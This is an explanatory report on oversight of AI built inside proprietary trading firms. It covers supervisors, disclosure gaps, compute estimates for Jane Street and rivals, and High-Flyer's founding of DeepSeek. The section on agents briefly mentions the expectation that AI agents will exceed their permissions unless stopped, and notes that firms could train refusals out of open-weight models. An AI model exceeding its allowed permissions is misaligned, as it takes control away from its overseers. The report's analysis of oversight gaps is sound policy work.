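# Overseeing advanced AI built inside quantitative trading firms

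## What is a proprietary trading firm, and who supervises it?

Quantitative trading means using mathematical models and software to decide what to buy and sell in financial markets. Banks and hedge funds do it, and so do proprietary trading firms, such as Jane Street in New York, which trade with their own money. British officials prefer the name "principal trading firms". In *Frenemies at the gates*, a speech for the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, Jackson (2026) said that the largest of these firms now earn as much from trading as the major global investment banks.

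Some of these firms also train their own AI models, using computing hardware in quantities that only AI laboratories (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose main business is general AI) used to buy. The trading firms publish almost nothing about the results. Could very capable or very autonomous AI emerge inside such a firm, and who would know? That depends largely on whom the firm is accountable to, which depends first on whose money it trades.

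### Whose money, and who must hear about it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers, proposed a definition of a proprietary trading firm in *Regulatory Notice 15-13* (2015). Under that definition, the firm has no customers, it trades only its own capital, and its traders are its owners, employees or contractors.

Many of these firms are market makers. A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell an asset, say at $10.00 and $10.01, and earns the one-cent difference when it does both. It loses money if the price drops to $9.95 after it buys and before it sells, so predicting price moves even slightly better is worth a great deal over millions of trades.

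A hedge fund trades other people's money. It pools capital from wealthy or expert investors and charges them a fee, according to a 2024 report on hedge funds and AI by majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Its managers have a legal duty to act in those investors' interest. Under the rules the report describes, a manager registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, must report on its funds' basic operations and strategies once they reach $150 million. At $500 million, the reports become quarterly and more detailed.

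Bank supervisors watch a bank's solvency because it holds depositors' money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big banks also traded heavily on their own account. Reforms after the crisis pushed them back towards serving clients, and proprietary trading firms took over much of the trading they gave up.

A proprietary trading firm has no depositors or outside investors, and it sends out no monthly valuations or investor letters. Jackson called the public information about such firms "scant". A regulator supervises the firm's brokerage arm, but the group can hold risky positions through affiliates that no regulator supervises.

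The banks that lend to these firms and guarantee their trades have more influence over them than any other outsiders, because a bank can demand information as a condition of business. Jackson found that banks had improved the disclosures they ask of hedge funds. In several cases, though, the new arrangements did not cover trading firms because they did not fit the banks' internal client categories. Some of those firms now run strategies much like a hedge fund's and hold positions for longer.

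### One automated trade, step by step

In algorithmic trading, software decides some or all of the timing, price and size of orders. Take a market maker in a single share.

The trade starts with market data, the exchange's broadcast of new orders, cancellations and sales. The fastest firms relay messages between trading centres by microwave, at close to the speed of light, and measure execution times in microseconds (millionths of a second) or even nanoseconds (billionths).

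A model then turns the stream of data into a forecast of the price a moment later. At Jane Street, neural networks drive the trading strategies, according to its recruitment page *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*. A neural network is a program with very many adjustable numbers, which training adjusts until the forecasts fit past data. The firm tells applicants that this is hard because most of the data is noise, the patterns shift after an election, a pandemic or a new regulation, and the firm's own trades change the prices it wants to predict.

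Suppose the forecast is $10.03 and someone is selling at $10.00. If the gap covers the costs of trading, the software writes an order to buy 200 shares at $10.00 or less, and no person looks at it.

Before an order leaves the firm, it must pass the pre-trade controls, automatic checks that block an order if, for example, it is too large or would take the firm over a risk limit. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) and judged these controls adequate at all ten. Many firms ran them on an internal server, so that an order that failed the checks could not get past the firm's own gateway. The FCA also found that some compliance staff had only a weak grasp of how the controls worked. Staff do most of their checking before a new algorithm is in full use, by running it in simulation, letting it place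 small pilot trades, and widening its use in phases. They approve the algorithm rather than the individual trades, which they see afterwards, if at all.

The order can now go through a bank's trading platform, where the bank applies its own checks, or over the firm's direct connection to the exchange, which bypasses those checks. At the exchange, a computer keeps a list of waiting orders and matches the purchase with the cheapest offer. Some exchanges also impose limits on each firm, though some of these limits add purchases to sales even though the two offset each other.

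Clearing comes last. A central counterparty stands between buyer and seller so that neither has to trust the other, and a bank commonly guarantees the trading firm's side. According to the Bank of England's *Does the reliance of principal trading firms on banks pose a risk*, only a small number of banks offer this service to trading firms, although such firms accounted for about 53% of gross trading volume in FTSE 100 futures.

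When the firm trades directly, the guaranteeing bank learns of the trades only after they happen. Collecting and adding up the trade reports takes seconds, or tens of seconds in busy periods, and minutes can pass before a person acts. In some markets the bank receives the trades only at the end of the day. A faulty program that sent just one order per millisecond would send 60,000 in the first minute. If the bank spots the fault first, its staff have to reach the firm and ask it to stop, and perhaps trigger cut-offs at several exchanges as well. Jackson considers such an accident improbable but potentially severe. The detection lag is the time between the start of a failure and its discovery by someone able to act on it.

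### Some AI vocabulary

The forecasting model in that trade does one job, unlike a foundation model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. AI safety laws in California and New York define a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Both states count a foundation model as a frontier model if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total. Ten thousand such chips running continuously at full speed would take 116 days.

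Other definitions of a frontier model are based on ability. In 2024, the Technology Advisory Committee, which advises the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, adopted one covering general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. An inspector can estimate the number of operations from records of chips and running time, but judging ability requires testing the model.

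An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with little human direction. An ordinary trading algorithm also acts without a person at each step, but it chooses from a few set actions, such as buying, selling, cancelling or waiting, while an agent works out the steps as it goes. Internal deployment means that an organisation uses a model it has built without releasing it to outsiders. AI laboratories often do this before launching a model, but a trading firm may never release its model at all.

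The Senate committee staff spoke to six hedge funds and concluded that all of them used systems that fit the definition of AI Congress had adopted for the 2019 defence budget act. Several of the funds replied that they did not consider these systems AI. If a regulator simply asks firms whether they use AI, some that do may say no.

### The supervisors and their purposes

In the United States, a trading firm's supervisor depends on what it trades and what kind of company it is. The SEC covers shares and other securities. The CFTC covers derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows that of something else, such as wheat or a share index. Below these agencies, the exchanges write and enforce rules for their own members, and FINRA examines brokers, watches trading and brings disciplinary cases, as it explains in *How We Operate*. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial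 Services* (2025) notes that, as a result, two firms of different types can do much the same thing under different regulators and rules.

For years many proprietary trading firms were not members of FINRA. An SEC rule excused a broker from membership if it belonged to an exchange, had no customer accounts and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading elsewhere. Profits from trading for its own account through another broker did not count towards the $1,000, so a firm could do a very large business and remain exempt. In 2015 FINRA knew of about 125 brokers outside its membership and estimated that about 85 were proprietary trading firms. The SEC proposed that year to narrow the exemption, and in 2023 it replaced the part that these firms relied on with two small exceptions, as the law firm Katten explained in *FINRA gains greater jurisdiction and members*. Membership lets FINRA see a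 firm's trading, but much of the rulebook doesn't apply to these firms because they have no customers. For instance, FINRA checks that brokers get their customers a good price and do not trade ahead of customers' orders.

In Britain, the FCA regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms, while the Prudential Regulation Authority oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and major investment firms. In the European Union, national authorities supervise trading firms day to day. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates them and directly supervises only a few kinds of business, such as credit rating agencies. India's markets regulator is the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), a statutory body since 1992.

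The table gives these bodies' formal purposes. Parliament set the FCA's in Part 1A (*The Regulators*) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

| Body | What it exists to do |
|---|---|
| SEC (US) | Protect investors; keep markets fair, orderly and efficient; help companies raise capital |
| CFTC (US) | Promote the integrity, resilience and vibrancy of derivatives markets |
| FINRA (US) | Protect investors and the integrity of markets |
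| FCA (UK) | Make markets function well, through consumer protection, market integrity and competition |
| ESMA (EU) | Protect investors; promote orderly markets; safeguard financial stability |
| SEBI (India) | Protect investors; develop and regulate the securities market |

None of these mandates mentions AI. Financial regulators' concern about AI is that it could disrupt markets. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said in 2023 that a financial crash caused by AI was "nearly unavoidable". Regulators also told the Senate committee staff that they write "technology-neutral" rules, which apply to what a firm does, whatever software it uses. Their responsibilities therefore cover a trading model that floods an exchange with bad orders, but not a model's ability to help a criminal break into a power grid's computers, so long as the firm only trades with it.

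### What laboratories and trading firms publish

When a leading AI laboratory releases a major model, it normally publishes a system card, a long document on what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and which safeguards the company added. The leading laboratories also publish safety frameworks, which are standing policies that list dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and the precautions the company will take if a model acquires them. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR, test some of the models and report on them. The company chooses much of what goes into its documents, and it usually publishes a system card only when it releases a model, so outsiders learn less about models kept inside the laboratory. Even so, anyone can read the published documents and challenge them.

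Jane Street writes about its models on a page for job applicants. The firm describes itself as a research lab "with a trading desk attached" and mentions tens of thousands of high-end GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), more than an exabyte of stored data and its own model designs. On that page, it does not name any model, disclose training compute or test results, or say what a model may do without a person's approval.

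Much of the difference is commercial. A laboratory sells access to its models and needs customers to trust them, while a trading firm profits from forecasts that its rivals lack, and any detail it publishes may help them catch up. Having outside investors would not necessarily lead a firm to disclose more. Hedge funds have outside investors, but the Senate committee staff found that funds describe their use of AI to them only in general terms and leave out how they review their systems. The CFTC Technology Advisory Committee reported that it lacked direct knowledge of which registered firms were using AI.

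### General AI and autonomous specialists

Trading firms could develop two quite different kinds of AI without disclosing it. One is general AI, a model that reasons, writes software and handles unfamiliar subjects about as well as the best models from AI laboratories. A firm might want one to read news, company accounts and research papers as an analyst does. The other is a specialised, highly autonomous system. It might know little beyond markets, yet design and test its own strategies, commit the firm's money and run for weeks with hardly any human direction.

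An AI system can be general without being autonomous, or autonomous without being general. A highly capable general model may act only when an employee types a question, while a trading system that cannot write text might control billions of dollars. Signs of general AI would be training compute, large collections of text and the kind of researchers a firm hires. Autonomy depends on the permissions a firm gives its software and how often a person has to approve what it does. The law makes a similar distinction. California and New York wrote their statutes around foundation models, and a model trained only on prices and orders hardly fits that description, however much freedom it has. Financial rules do apply to such a model once it starts to trade, but they were written with disorderly markets in mind.

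## How much computing power and money do trading firms put into AI?

Computing power is the easiest sign to estimate from outside that a firm might be building general AI. Chips are expensive, and the companies that rent them out like to announce big customers. Trading firms also advertise their hardware to attract researchers. "The more compute power, the more interesting the employer," wrote McMurray in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, a survey of firms' websites and vacancies from October 2026. Firms therefore have a reason to exaggerate, and nobody audits their job adverts. A signed contract announced by one of the parties is better evidence than an advert. Press reports based on unnamed sources are less reliable than such a contract but more reliable than an advert.

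### Jane Street

In April 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave (2026) announced that Jane Street had committed about $6 billion to use its data centres, including systems with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware. Jane Street also bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares at $109 each. The announcement doesn't include the number of chips or the length of the contract. A CoreWeave sales executive says in the announcement that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab", but CoreWeave has a commercial interest in praising such a large customer.

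A second contract is larger but less certain. Jane Street agreed to pay the data centre company Crusoe about $13 billion over five years, according to Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Neither company had responded to Reuters. The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe* put the combined value of the two cloud contracts at around $19 billion and noted that the chips, sites and delivery schedule were undisclosed.

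Jane Street also owns hardware. Its *A look inside our newest data center* describes a site in Texas with 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks, liquid cooling and roughly 8,000 km of optical fibre. The occasion was a filmed tour for Dwarkesh Patel, on whose podcast the firm advertises for staff. The tour is publicity, but the exact count and the filming make this figure more believable than the "tens of thousands" of GPUs mentioned in the firm's job adverts.

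Jane Street's stock of GPUs has apparently grown fast. In spring 2026, eFinancialCareers' *Jane Street's AI jobs have more going for them than $300k salaries* recalled that the site had guessed a year earlier that the firm had 5,000. In May 2026 Ron Minsky, who co-leads Jane Street's technology group, said that the firm ran tens of thousands and expected to reach hundreds of thousands before long. In *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, the Chinese journalist 杨 reported Minsky's remarks along with a Bloomberg story that the firm was in early talks with technology, cryptocurrency and finance companies about new data centres for training its own models. The data centres would have 100 to 200 megawatts (MW) of capacity, though the firm had not settled the sites or the size.

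Minsky said that a shortage of computing power was holding back experiments, and that no single site could draw enough electricity for everything the firm wanted to run. *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, the blogger songkwwwwwww's summary of a longer interview with Minsky and a colleague, reports that Jane Street may leave out backup diesel generators at sites that only train models, because waiting for them can delay use of the chips by six months. A training run can survive a power cut more easily than a live trading system can.

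### The other firms

McMurray's survey covers eight of Jane Street's competitors. The table's middle column comes from the firms' own websites and job adverts, and the last column lists the cloud companies they reportedly rent from.

| Firm | Its own description of its hardware | Cloud suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| XTX Markets | Over 25,000 GPUs | None listed |
| Hudson River Trading | Clusters "larger than most national labs" | CoreWeave, Lambda, Google, Amazon |
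| Citadel Securities | No chip count | Google |
| Jump Trading | Thousands of GPUs and TPUs | None listed |
| Susquehanna | Thousands of GPUs | None listed |
| Tower Research | Thousands of computers, some with GPUs | None listed |
| Quadrature | 2,000 GPUs | None listed |
| DRW | No chip count | QumulusAI |

XTX Markets, a British firm, is the only large trading firm to give a fairly precise total for its GPUs, which has risen from 20,000 in 2024. According to eFinancialCareers, XTX announced in 2025 that it was building five data centres in Finland for $1 billion, due to be completed in 2026.

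Hudson River Trading became a CoreWeave customer in March 2026 and expanded the arrangement in August. *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure* (Faridi, 2026) described the new contract as multi-year and worth several billion dollars, without giving an exact sum. The firm has also built a data centre in the caverns of a Norwegian mountain, cooled by water from a nearby fjord, according to a Bloomberg feature of 22 October 2026 that McMurray relayed the next day. Disruption Banking put the firm's AI spending at $1 billion a year.

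Citadel Securities apparently owns no data centre. It signed a contract with Google in 2024, and according to the same Bloomberg feature it has greatly increased its use of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The firm told Bloomberg that TPUs were four times more powerful than GPUs and 30% cheaper. Outsiders can't convert that comparison into an amount of computing power without knowing which GPU and which task the firm meant.

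In September, Butcher (2026) reported in *Millennium & Point72 adding data centre expertise* that Jump Trading claims to have three "large purpose built" research data centres. Butcher also found that the big hedge funds were hiring data centre specialists but did not yet seem to be building their own sites.

Chip counts can mislead even when they are accurate. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs about 3×10^14 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and its successor, the H100, performs about 10^15. A firm with 25,000 A100s therefore has less than a third of the computing power of a firm with 25,000 H100s, though both would advertise the same number of chips.

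### What could these chips train?

A rough estimate of training compute needs only four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training program achieves. The chip spends the rest of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Take the Texas site. Jane Street doesn't name the chip, but 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks makes 72 to a rack, which matches Nvidia's standard rack for its Blackwell generation. A Blackwell chip of that kind reaches about 2.5×10^15 operations a second, so that is the assumed peak. Assume also 40% utilisation, a respectable figure for a large language model, and 90 days of uninterrupted training, or about 7.8 million seconds:

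4,032 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 3×10^25 operations

That is a little under a third of the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. The site would need about 287 days to reach the threshold.

If all 25,000 of XTX's GPUs were as fast as an H100, at 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation were again 40%, they would perform 10^19 useful operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 116 days.

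The result is proportional to each input, so an error in any input changes the result by the same percentage. Training at lower numerical precision could roughly double the speed. Utilisation could be well below 40%, because by Minsky's account Jane Street's models are small for the amount of data they take in, and much of the engineering goes into feeding data to the chips quickly enough.

Rented capacity probably matters more than either of these clusters. Spread evenly, the reported Crusoe contract comes to $2.6 billion a year. At a guessed price of $4 per chip per hour, that would rent about 74,000 chips around the clock. If they were as fast as the ones in Texas and all worked on a single model, they would pass 10^26 operations in a little over two weeks. At $8, the run would take a month. It could also take longer if the chips were split among distant sites, because chips training one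 model have to exchange results constantly.

So at least one trading firm has probably contracted for enough hardware to train a model above the threshold, but that doesn't show that it has trained one. According to songkwwwwwww's summary, Jane Street wanted the CoreWeave capacity so that its researchers could try many different designs quickly, and it prefers specialised models to a single general one. It retrains models as markets shift and uses idle hours to simulate past trading. A cluster could run at full capacity for years on such work without any one model coming near 10^26.

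### Next to the AI laboratories

The leading laboratories seldom publish the training compute of their largest models, so it is easier to compare hardware. *xAI Colossus Hits 2 GW*, published in January 2026 by the data centre contractor Introl, reports that Elon Musk's AI laboratory xAI has 555,000 GPUs in Memphis, at a cost of $18 billion, and 2 gigawatts of power. That is 22 times XTX's chip count. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, the site would perform about 1.7×10^27 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, about 55 times the figure for Jane Street's Texas site. At that rate, Colossus could pass 10^26 operations in about five days.

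The Texas site is more comparable to one of xAI's smaller clusters, in Atlanta. Globaia, a dataset of AI data centres, lists that cluster as having 11,000 H100s and about 1,450 A100s. It probably came into use around February 2025. It drew 17 MW and cost about $0.66 billion. On the assumptions above, the Texas site is slightly less powerful.

At the power per chip implied by the Atlanta figures, the 100 to 200 MW in Jane Street's building plans would supply roughly 70,000 to 145,000 GPUs. Newer chips draw more electricity, so there would be fewer of them, but each would do more computation. The planned power capacity is between 5% and 10% of that of Colossus.

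The gap in spending is even wider. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported that the biggest technology companies were expected to spend $745 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. Jane Street's two multi-year cloud contracts total about 2.6% of that. The Next Web wrote that the firm had contracted more AI compute than most model developers ever would, which may well be true because most developers are small. It also described Jane Street as outspending most laboratories and "hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, but it is plainly wrong about the hyperscalers.

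The largest trading firms have much less computing hardware than the leading AI laboratories, perhaps a tenth as much or less, but probably more than most universities and start-ups. If Jane Street reaches hundreds of thousands of GPUs, it will have about as many as Colossus had in January 2026, though the laboratories will have more by then.

### Where the money comes from

With only 3,500 employees, Jane Street made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, 11% more than JPMorgan Chase, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Private Equity Wire's *Jane Street explores up to $15bn private credit refinancing* reported that the firm took in another $16.1 billion (about $180 million a day) in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the figure for a year earlier.

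At $4 per chip-hour, the 116-day run on 25,000 chips would cost about $280 million, or less than two days of that revenue. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to this, possibly multiplying the total several times over. Even so, Jane Street could pay for a training run above 10^26 operations without outside investors. A start-up lab would have to raise the money from investors, and so would have to tell them something about what it was building.

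Revenue overstates how much a firm has to spend, because the firm still has to pay its staff and lenders out of it. Revenue also includes investment gains, and some of Jane Street's investments are in AI companies. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that private holdings added about $830 million to the firm's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, about 12% of the total, and that Anthropic accounted for the vast majority of the $830 million. Jane Street has also invested in CoreWeave and in the chip designer Etched, where it led a $700 million funding round.

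These stakes tie Jane Street's finances to the AI industry but do not necessarily give it early access to the industry's models. When Anthropic let selected organisations test Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, eFinancialCareers noticed only one financial firm among those named, the hedge fund Balyasny.

Trading firms' stakes in AI can also lose money. In July 2026 Jane Street lost about $15 billion, its first losing month in about a decade. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade*, traced part of the loss to the firm's investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI shares, and part to trades in Asian markets. Jane Street's trading revenue for the year so far still exceeded $40 billion. News of the Crusoe contract came less than three weeks after news of the loss, so the loss does not seem to have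 reduced the firm's demand for computing power.

Jane Street does use other people's money when it borrows. In August it issued $14.6 billion of bonds, mostly to replace older debt, and Doherty and colleagues reported that the refinancing would also help pay for technology infrastructure. Lenders can make demands, but they mainly care whether the firm will repay them. They can judge that partly from its accounts, but would learn little about it from safety tests of its models.

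### How much did the firms have to disclose?

Almost none of these figures come from disclosures that trading firms were required to make. The chip counts come from recruitment and publicity material. CoreWeave, which is listed on Nasdaq, had its own reasons to announce a $6 billion order. Unnamed sources revealed the Crusoe contract, and The Next Web noted that Crusoe was by then already seeking a loan against its contracts with Jane Street. Outsiders may learn more from the suppliers' borrowing than from the trading firms. Campbell's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours*, for example, reports on debt for another data centre deal connected to Jane Street.

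Jane Street gave holders of its public bonds quarterly financial reports. The August refinancing moved that debt to private lenders. *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*, a newsletter by debtserious, relayed Bloomberg's point that private debt would free the firm from those reports. Jane Street accepted higher borrowing costs in return for publishing less, according to a Financial Times report cited in a Chinese news story, 华尔街见闻's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*. The one-off costs alone were expected to run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

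The July loss came to light during the same refinancing. 财联社's *美量化巨头被曝，单月巨亏150亿美元* (2026) explained that Jane Street had to tell its prospective lenders about the loss. People who knew the figure passed it to journalists.

Like other large investment managers in the United States, Jane Street must file a public quarterly list, Form 13F, of its holdings in American-listed shares and certain related securities, including options. Blarkad's *JANE STREET GROUP, LLC* (2026) reproduces the firm's list for the end of March 2026, which has 11,403 holdings totaling $777 billion. That total counts options at the value of the underlying shares, so it is far larger than the amount the firm has at risk. The form covers shares in listed companies such as CoreWeave, but it did not cover Jane Street's stake in Anthropic, which was still privately held at the time. Firms do not report chips, cloud contracts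 or AI models on the form.

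## Could a trading firm produce general or highly autonomous AI?

Jane Street has probably contracted for enough chips to train a frontier model, but whether it ever trains one depends on what its researchers want to build. A trading firm could end up with very capable AI by training models on market data, building agents on top of models bought from AI laboratories, further training a model that someone else has published, or training a general model from scratch.

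### Models that predict prices

Jane Street's main trading models learn from the limit order book, the exchange's list of waiting orders, which changes with every new order, cancellation and sale. A researcher can train a model on those changes much as a developer trains a chatbot on text. Each event becomes a token, an item from a fixed vocabulary, and the model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it.

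*TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 524 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on billions of trades in more than 9,000 shares. *M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built using 31.9 billion orders and cancellations in 800 Chinese shares. The M3 model starts from a snapshot of the order book and generates a plausible sequence of future orders, which a simulated exchange matches, updating the book as it goes. A firm could use such a model to simulate the same afternoon with and without a large sale and compare the prices, whereas historical data shows only the version that happened.

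Researchers call these foundation models, but they are tiny next to the models that the California and New York laws have in view. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

With 524 million parameters and as many as 100 billion tokens, that gives about 3×10^20 operations, roughly 300,000 times less than the 10^26 threshold.

The models learn more than surface patterns. *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (2026) reports that simple linear formulas applied to a model's internal memory recovered 50% to 61% of the variation in trading volume, volatility and order-flow imbalance (how far buying pressure exceeds selling pressure). Human market makers watch the same quantities, but a model can track them very well without being able to read text.

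Trading firms publish little about their own generative models of market data. Jane Street's *Can you use autoregressive diffusion to generate market data?* (September 2026) describes a summer intern's attempt to generate market events using four years of data on American shares and a technique from image generation. The technique treats every quantity as continuous, and it handled real orders poorly because they bunch together at whole-number times and at prices one tick better than the best available. The post mentions what "an eventual generative model of market data might look like". The firm may not have a good model yet, or it may have one that it wouldn't describe on its blog.

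A price model can be highly autonomous in a narrow sense, since it may trade all day without anyone approving an order. People do still step in, and according to songkwwwwwww's summary of the Minsky interview, human traders at Jane Street do better than the models during market upheavals, which also bring a market maker's most profitable days. But stepping in gets harder as the models grow. In *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of Jane Street's podcast Signals and Threads, the researcher In Young Cho explained that someone who understands a simple model can adjust its coefficients by hand when a pandemic strikes. With a large neural network, there may be nobody who knows which numbers to change. Cho called this an uncomfortable realisation for traders who want a model to make sense.

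### Agents built on bought models

A language model from an AI laboratory can already read, reason and write software. A firm turns it into a research agent by giving it tools, such as a database of past prices and a computer to run programs. The agent proposes an idea, for example that shares fall after a company changes its auditor. It writes code to test the idea on past data, reads the result, revises the idea and tries again.

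*R&D-Agent-Quant* (2025) presents cooperating agents meant to automate the whole development of a trading strategy. The agents improve the input signals and the forecasting model together, while earlier systems handled the two separately.

Jump Trading appears to have gone beyond research. *Domain-Adapted Agents for Quantitative Research at Scale*, the abstract of the firm's talk for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, describes language models that turn text into live trading signals and multi-agent systems that combine many unstructured sources into forecasts for "human traders and automated strategies alike". If an automated strategy acts on an agent's forecast, the firm may well trade on it before anyone has read it. The abstract mentions precautions against hallucination (plausible but false output) and against testing a strategy with information that was not yet available at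 the simulated date. It gives no figures and doesn't state how much money the agents can influence.

The Chinese hedge fund Baiont Quant, which manages about $4 billion, plans to run many agents at once in its investment research. Hedgeweek's *Baiont Quant founder builds operating system for AI agents*, which relays a November 2026 Bloomberg report, reports that Baiont's founder, Feng Ji, has a separate start-up called Cosmic Dawn. It is writing an operating system that controls which files an agent can open and what it is allowed to do. Feng evidently expects agents to exceed their permissions unless they are stopped. Cosmic Dawn had not published its code or performance tests, so outsiders could not judge how well the controls work.

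*Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes how a trader at the Dutch trading firm Optiver gave several language models the firm's exam for interns, on which the median intern scores 61%. The models did about as well as the interns in many areas. They then played a trading simulation that Optiver uses to test traders after six months in the job, and did worse than the firm's traders. Typically, a model adjusted its price correctly after new information and made a sensible trade, but failed to adjust again when more information arrived. The models also traded too cautiously, even when they could explain why a larger trade was worthwhile.

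Those are serious weaknesses in an agent that has to run for weeks. But newer models beat older ones on both tests, and models have been improving quickly, so Optiver's results are a poor guide to how long the weaknesses will last.

A trading firm's shortest route to a highly autonomous system is to build an agent on an AI laboratory's model. The firm does not need to train a model, and it can make the agent more autonomous by changing its permissions. The agent's general ability comes from the laboratory's model, which the laboratory has normally tested and described in a published system card. Those tests do not cover the trading firm's tools, instructions and data, which can change what the model is able to do.

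### Open-weight models trained further

Some developers publish their models' parameters, also called weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on private machines and continue its training. This suits a secretive firm because its questions and data can stay on its own computers, whereas requests to a model rented from a laboratory usually pass through computers that the laboratory or a cloud company runs.

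Further training of an existing model can be cheap. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the compute used to train a large open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Initial training took almost all of the 2.788 million GPU-hours. The last stage, which taught the model to follow instructions and match human preferences, took 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of the total, and DeepSeek priced it at about $10,000. With 500 similar chips, that stage could be finished in ten hours. Experiments to find a good training recipe would cost more, but still far less than training a new model.

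There is little public evidence that trading firms do this. Jump describes fine-tuning language models (training them further on its own material), but its abstract does not name the models it started from. Cho said in the Signals and Threads episode that Jane Street was still thinking through the fine-tuning of foundation models. The firm was also deciding which tools to develop itself and which to develop with partners.

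Even a small trading firm could afford the hardware to further train a model downloaded from another developer, so estimates of a firm's total computing power are almost useless for judging whether it could produce general or highly autonomous AI. The result could be as general as the original model and as autonomous as the firm liked. The firm could also train away the model's habit of refusing certain requests or asking for confirmation, and the original developer would be unable to notice this or withdraw the model.

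### From scratch: High-Flyer and DeepSeek

Training a new general model is the most expensive route. There is one clear case of a trading firm's money and hardware leading to a prominent model, that of the Chinese quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, founded the fund in 2015 with a team that had no background in quantitative investing. By 2021 it managed over 100 billion yuan, around $15 billion.

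The fund bought more GPUs as it grew. Liang told Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that it had about 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. High-Flyer then built a supercomputer called Fire-Flyer ("Firefly" in some translations) with 1,100 GPUs, for about 200 million yuan. In 2021 it spent 1 billion yuan on Fire-Flyer 2, which had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. By 2023, according to the Chinese business press, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs.

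WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* describes the hedge fund's clusters as machines for analysing financial data. Liang, however, told Yu that for investing alone "just a few cards would be enough", and that curiosity about the limits of AI explained most of the rest of the purchase. By then he was launching an AI laboratory, so he had reason to present the purchase as foresight.

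The cluster's design partly supports both accounts. An, Bi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* that they chose a cheaper version of the A100 with slower connections between chips. It gave about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard system at 60% of the price per server. They considered it sufficient in 2021 because many popular models then had fewer than a billion parameters. When large language models arrived, they added faster links between the chips. High-Flyer had built a cluster for broad research, much bigger than Liang thought trading required, and later adapted it to language models.

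In April 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would expand beyond investing to "explore the essence of AGI", according to Fortune (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a person. A month later, DeepSeek began as a separate organisation under Liang, who told Yu that its models had no direct connection to finance. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek and lent it engineers. Liang had also approached venture capitalists, but found that many wanted products and a way to cash out sooner than a research laboratory could offer them.

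Fortune presents the move partly as a response to pressure. High-Flyer had lost money after regulators cracked down on quantitative trading, and the government was promoting advanced AI. The fund had shrunk to about $8 billion, yet it was still paying for all of DeepSeek's work in July 2024. Liang told Yu that month that the problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, and that it had never been money.

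DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. By the rule of thumb above:

6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 ≈ 3.3×10^24 operations

Training DeepSeek's model took about a thirtieth of the computation set by the 10^26 threshold. Jane Street's Texas site could do the same amount of computation in under ten days, on the assumptions used earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic that year.

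The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of the official training run at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. It explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out the years High-Flyer spent buying chips and training engineers. A trading firm trying to repeat the achievement would need those as well.

So a trading fund can start a leading AI laboratory. Doing so took profits, a large cluster, engineers used to running it and an owner who wanted to build AGI. Liang decided to build a general model and set up an organisation to do so; the model did not emerge unexpectedly from a trading model.

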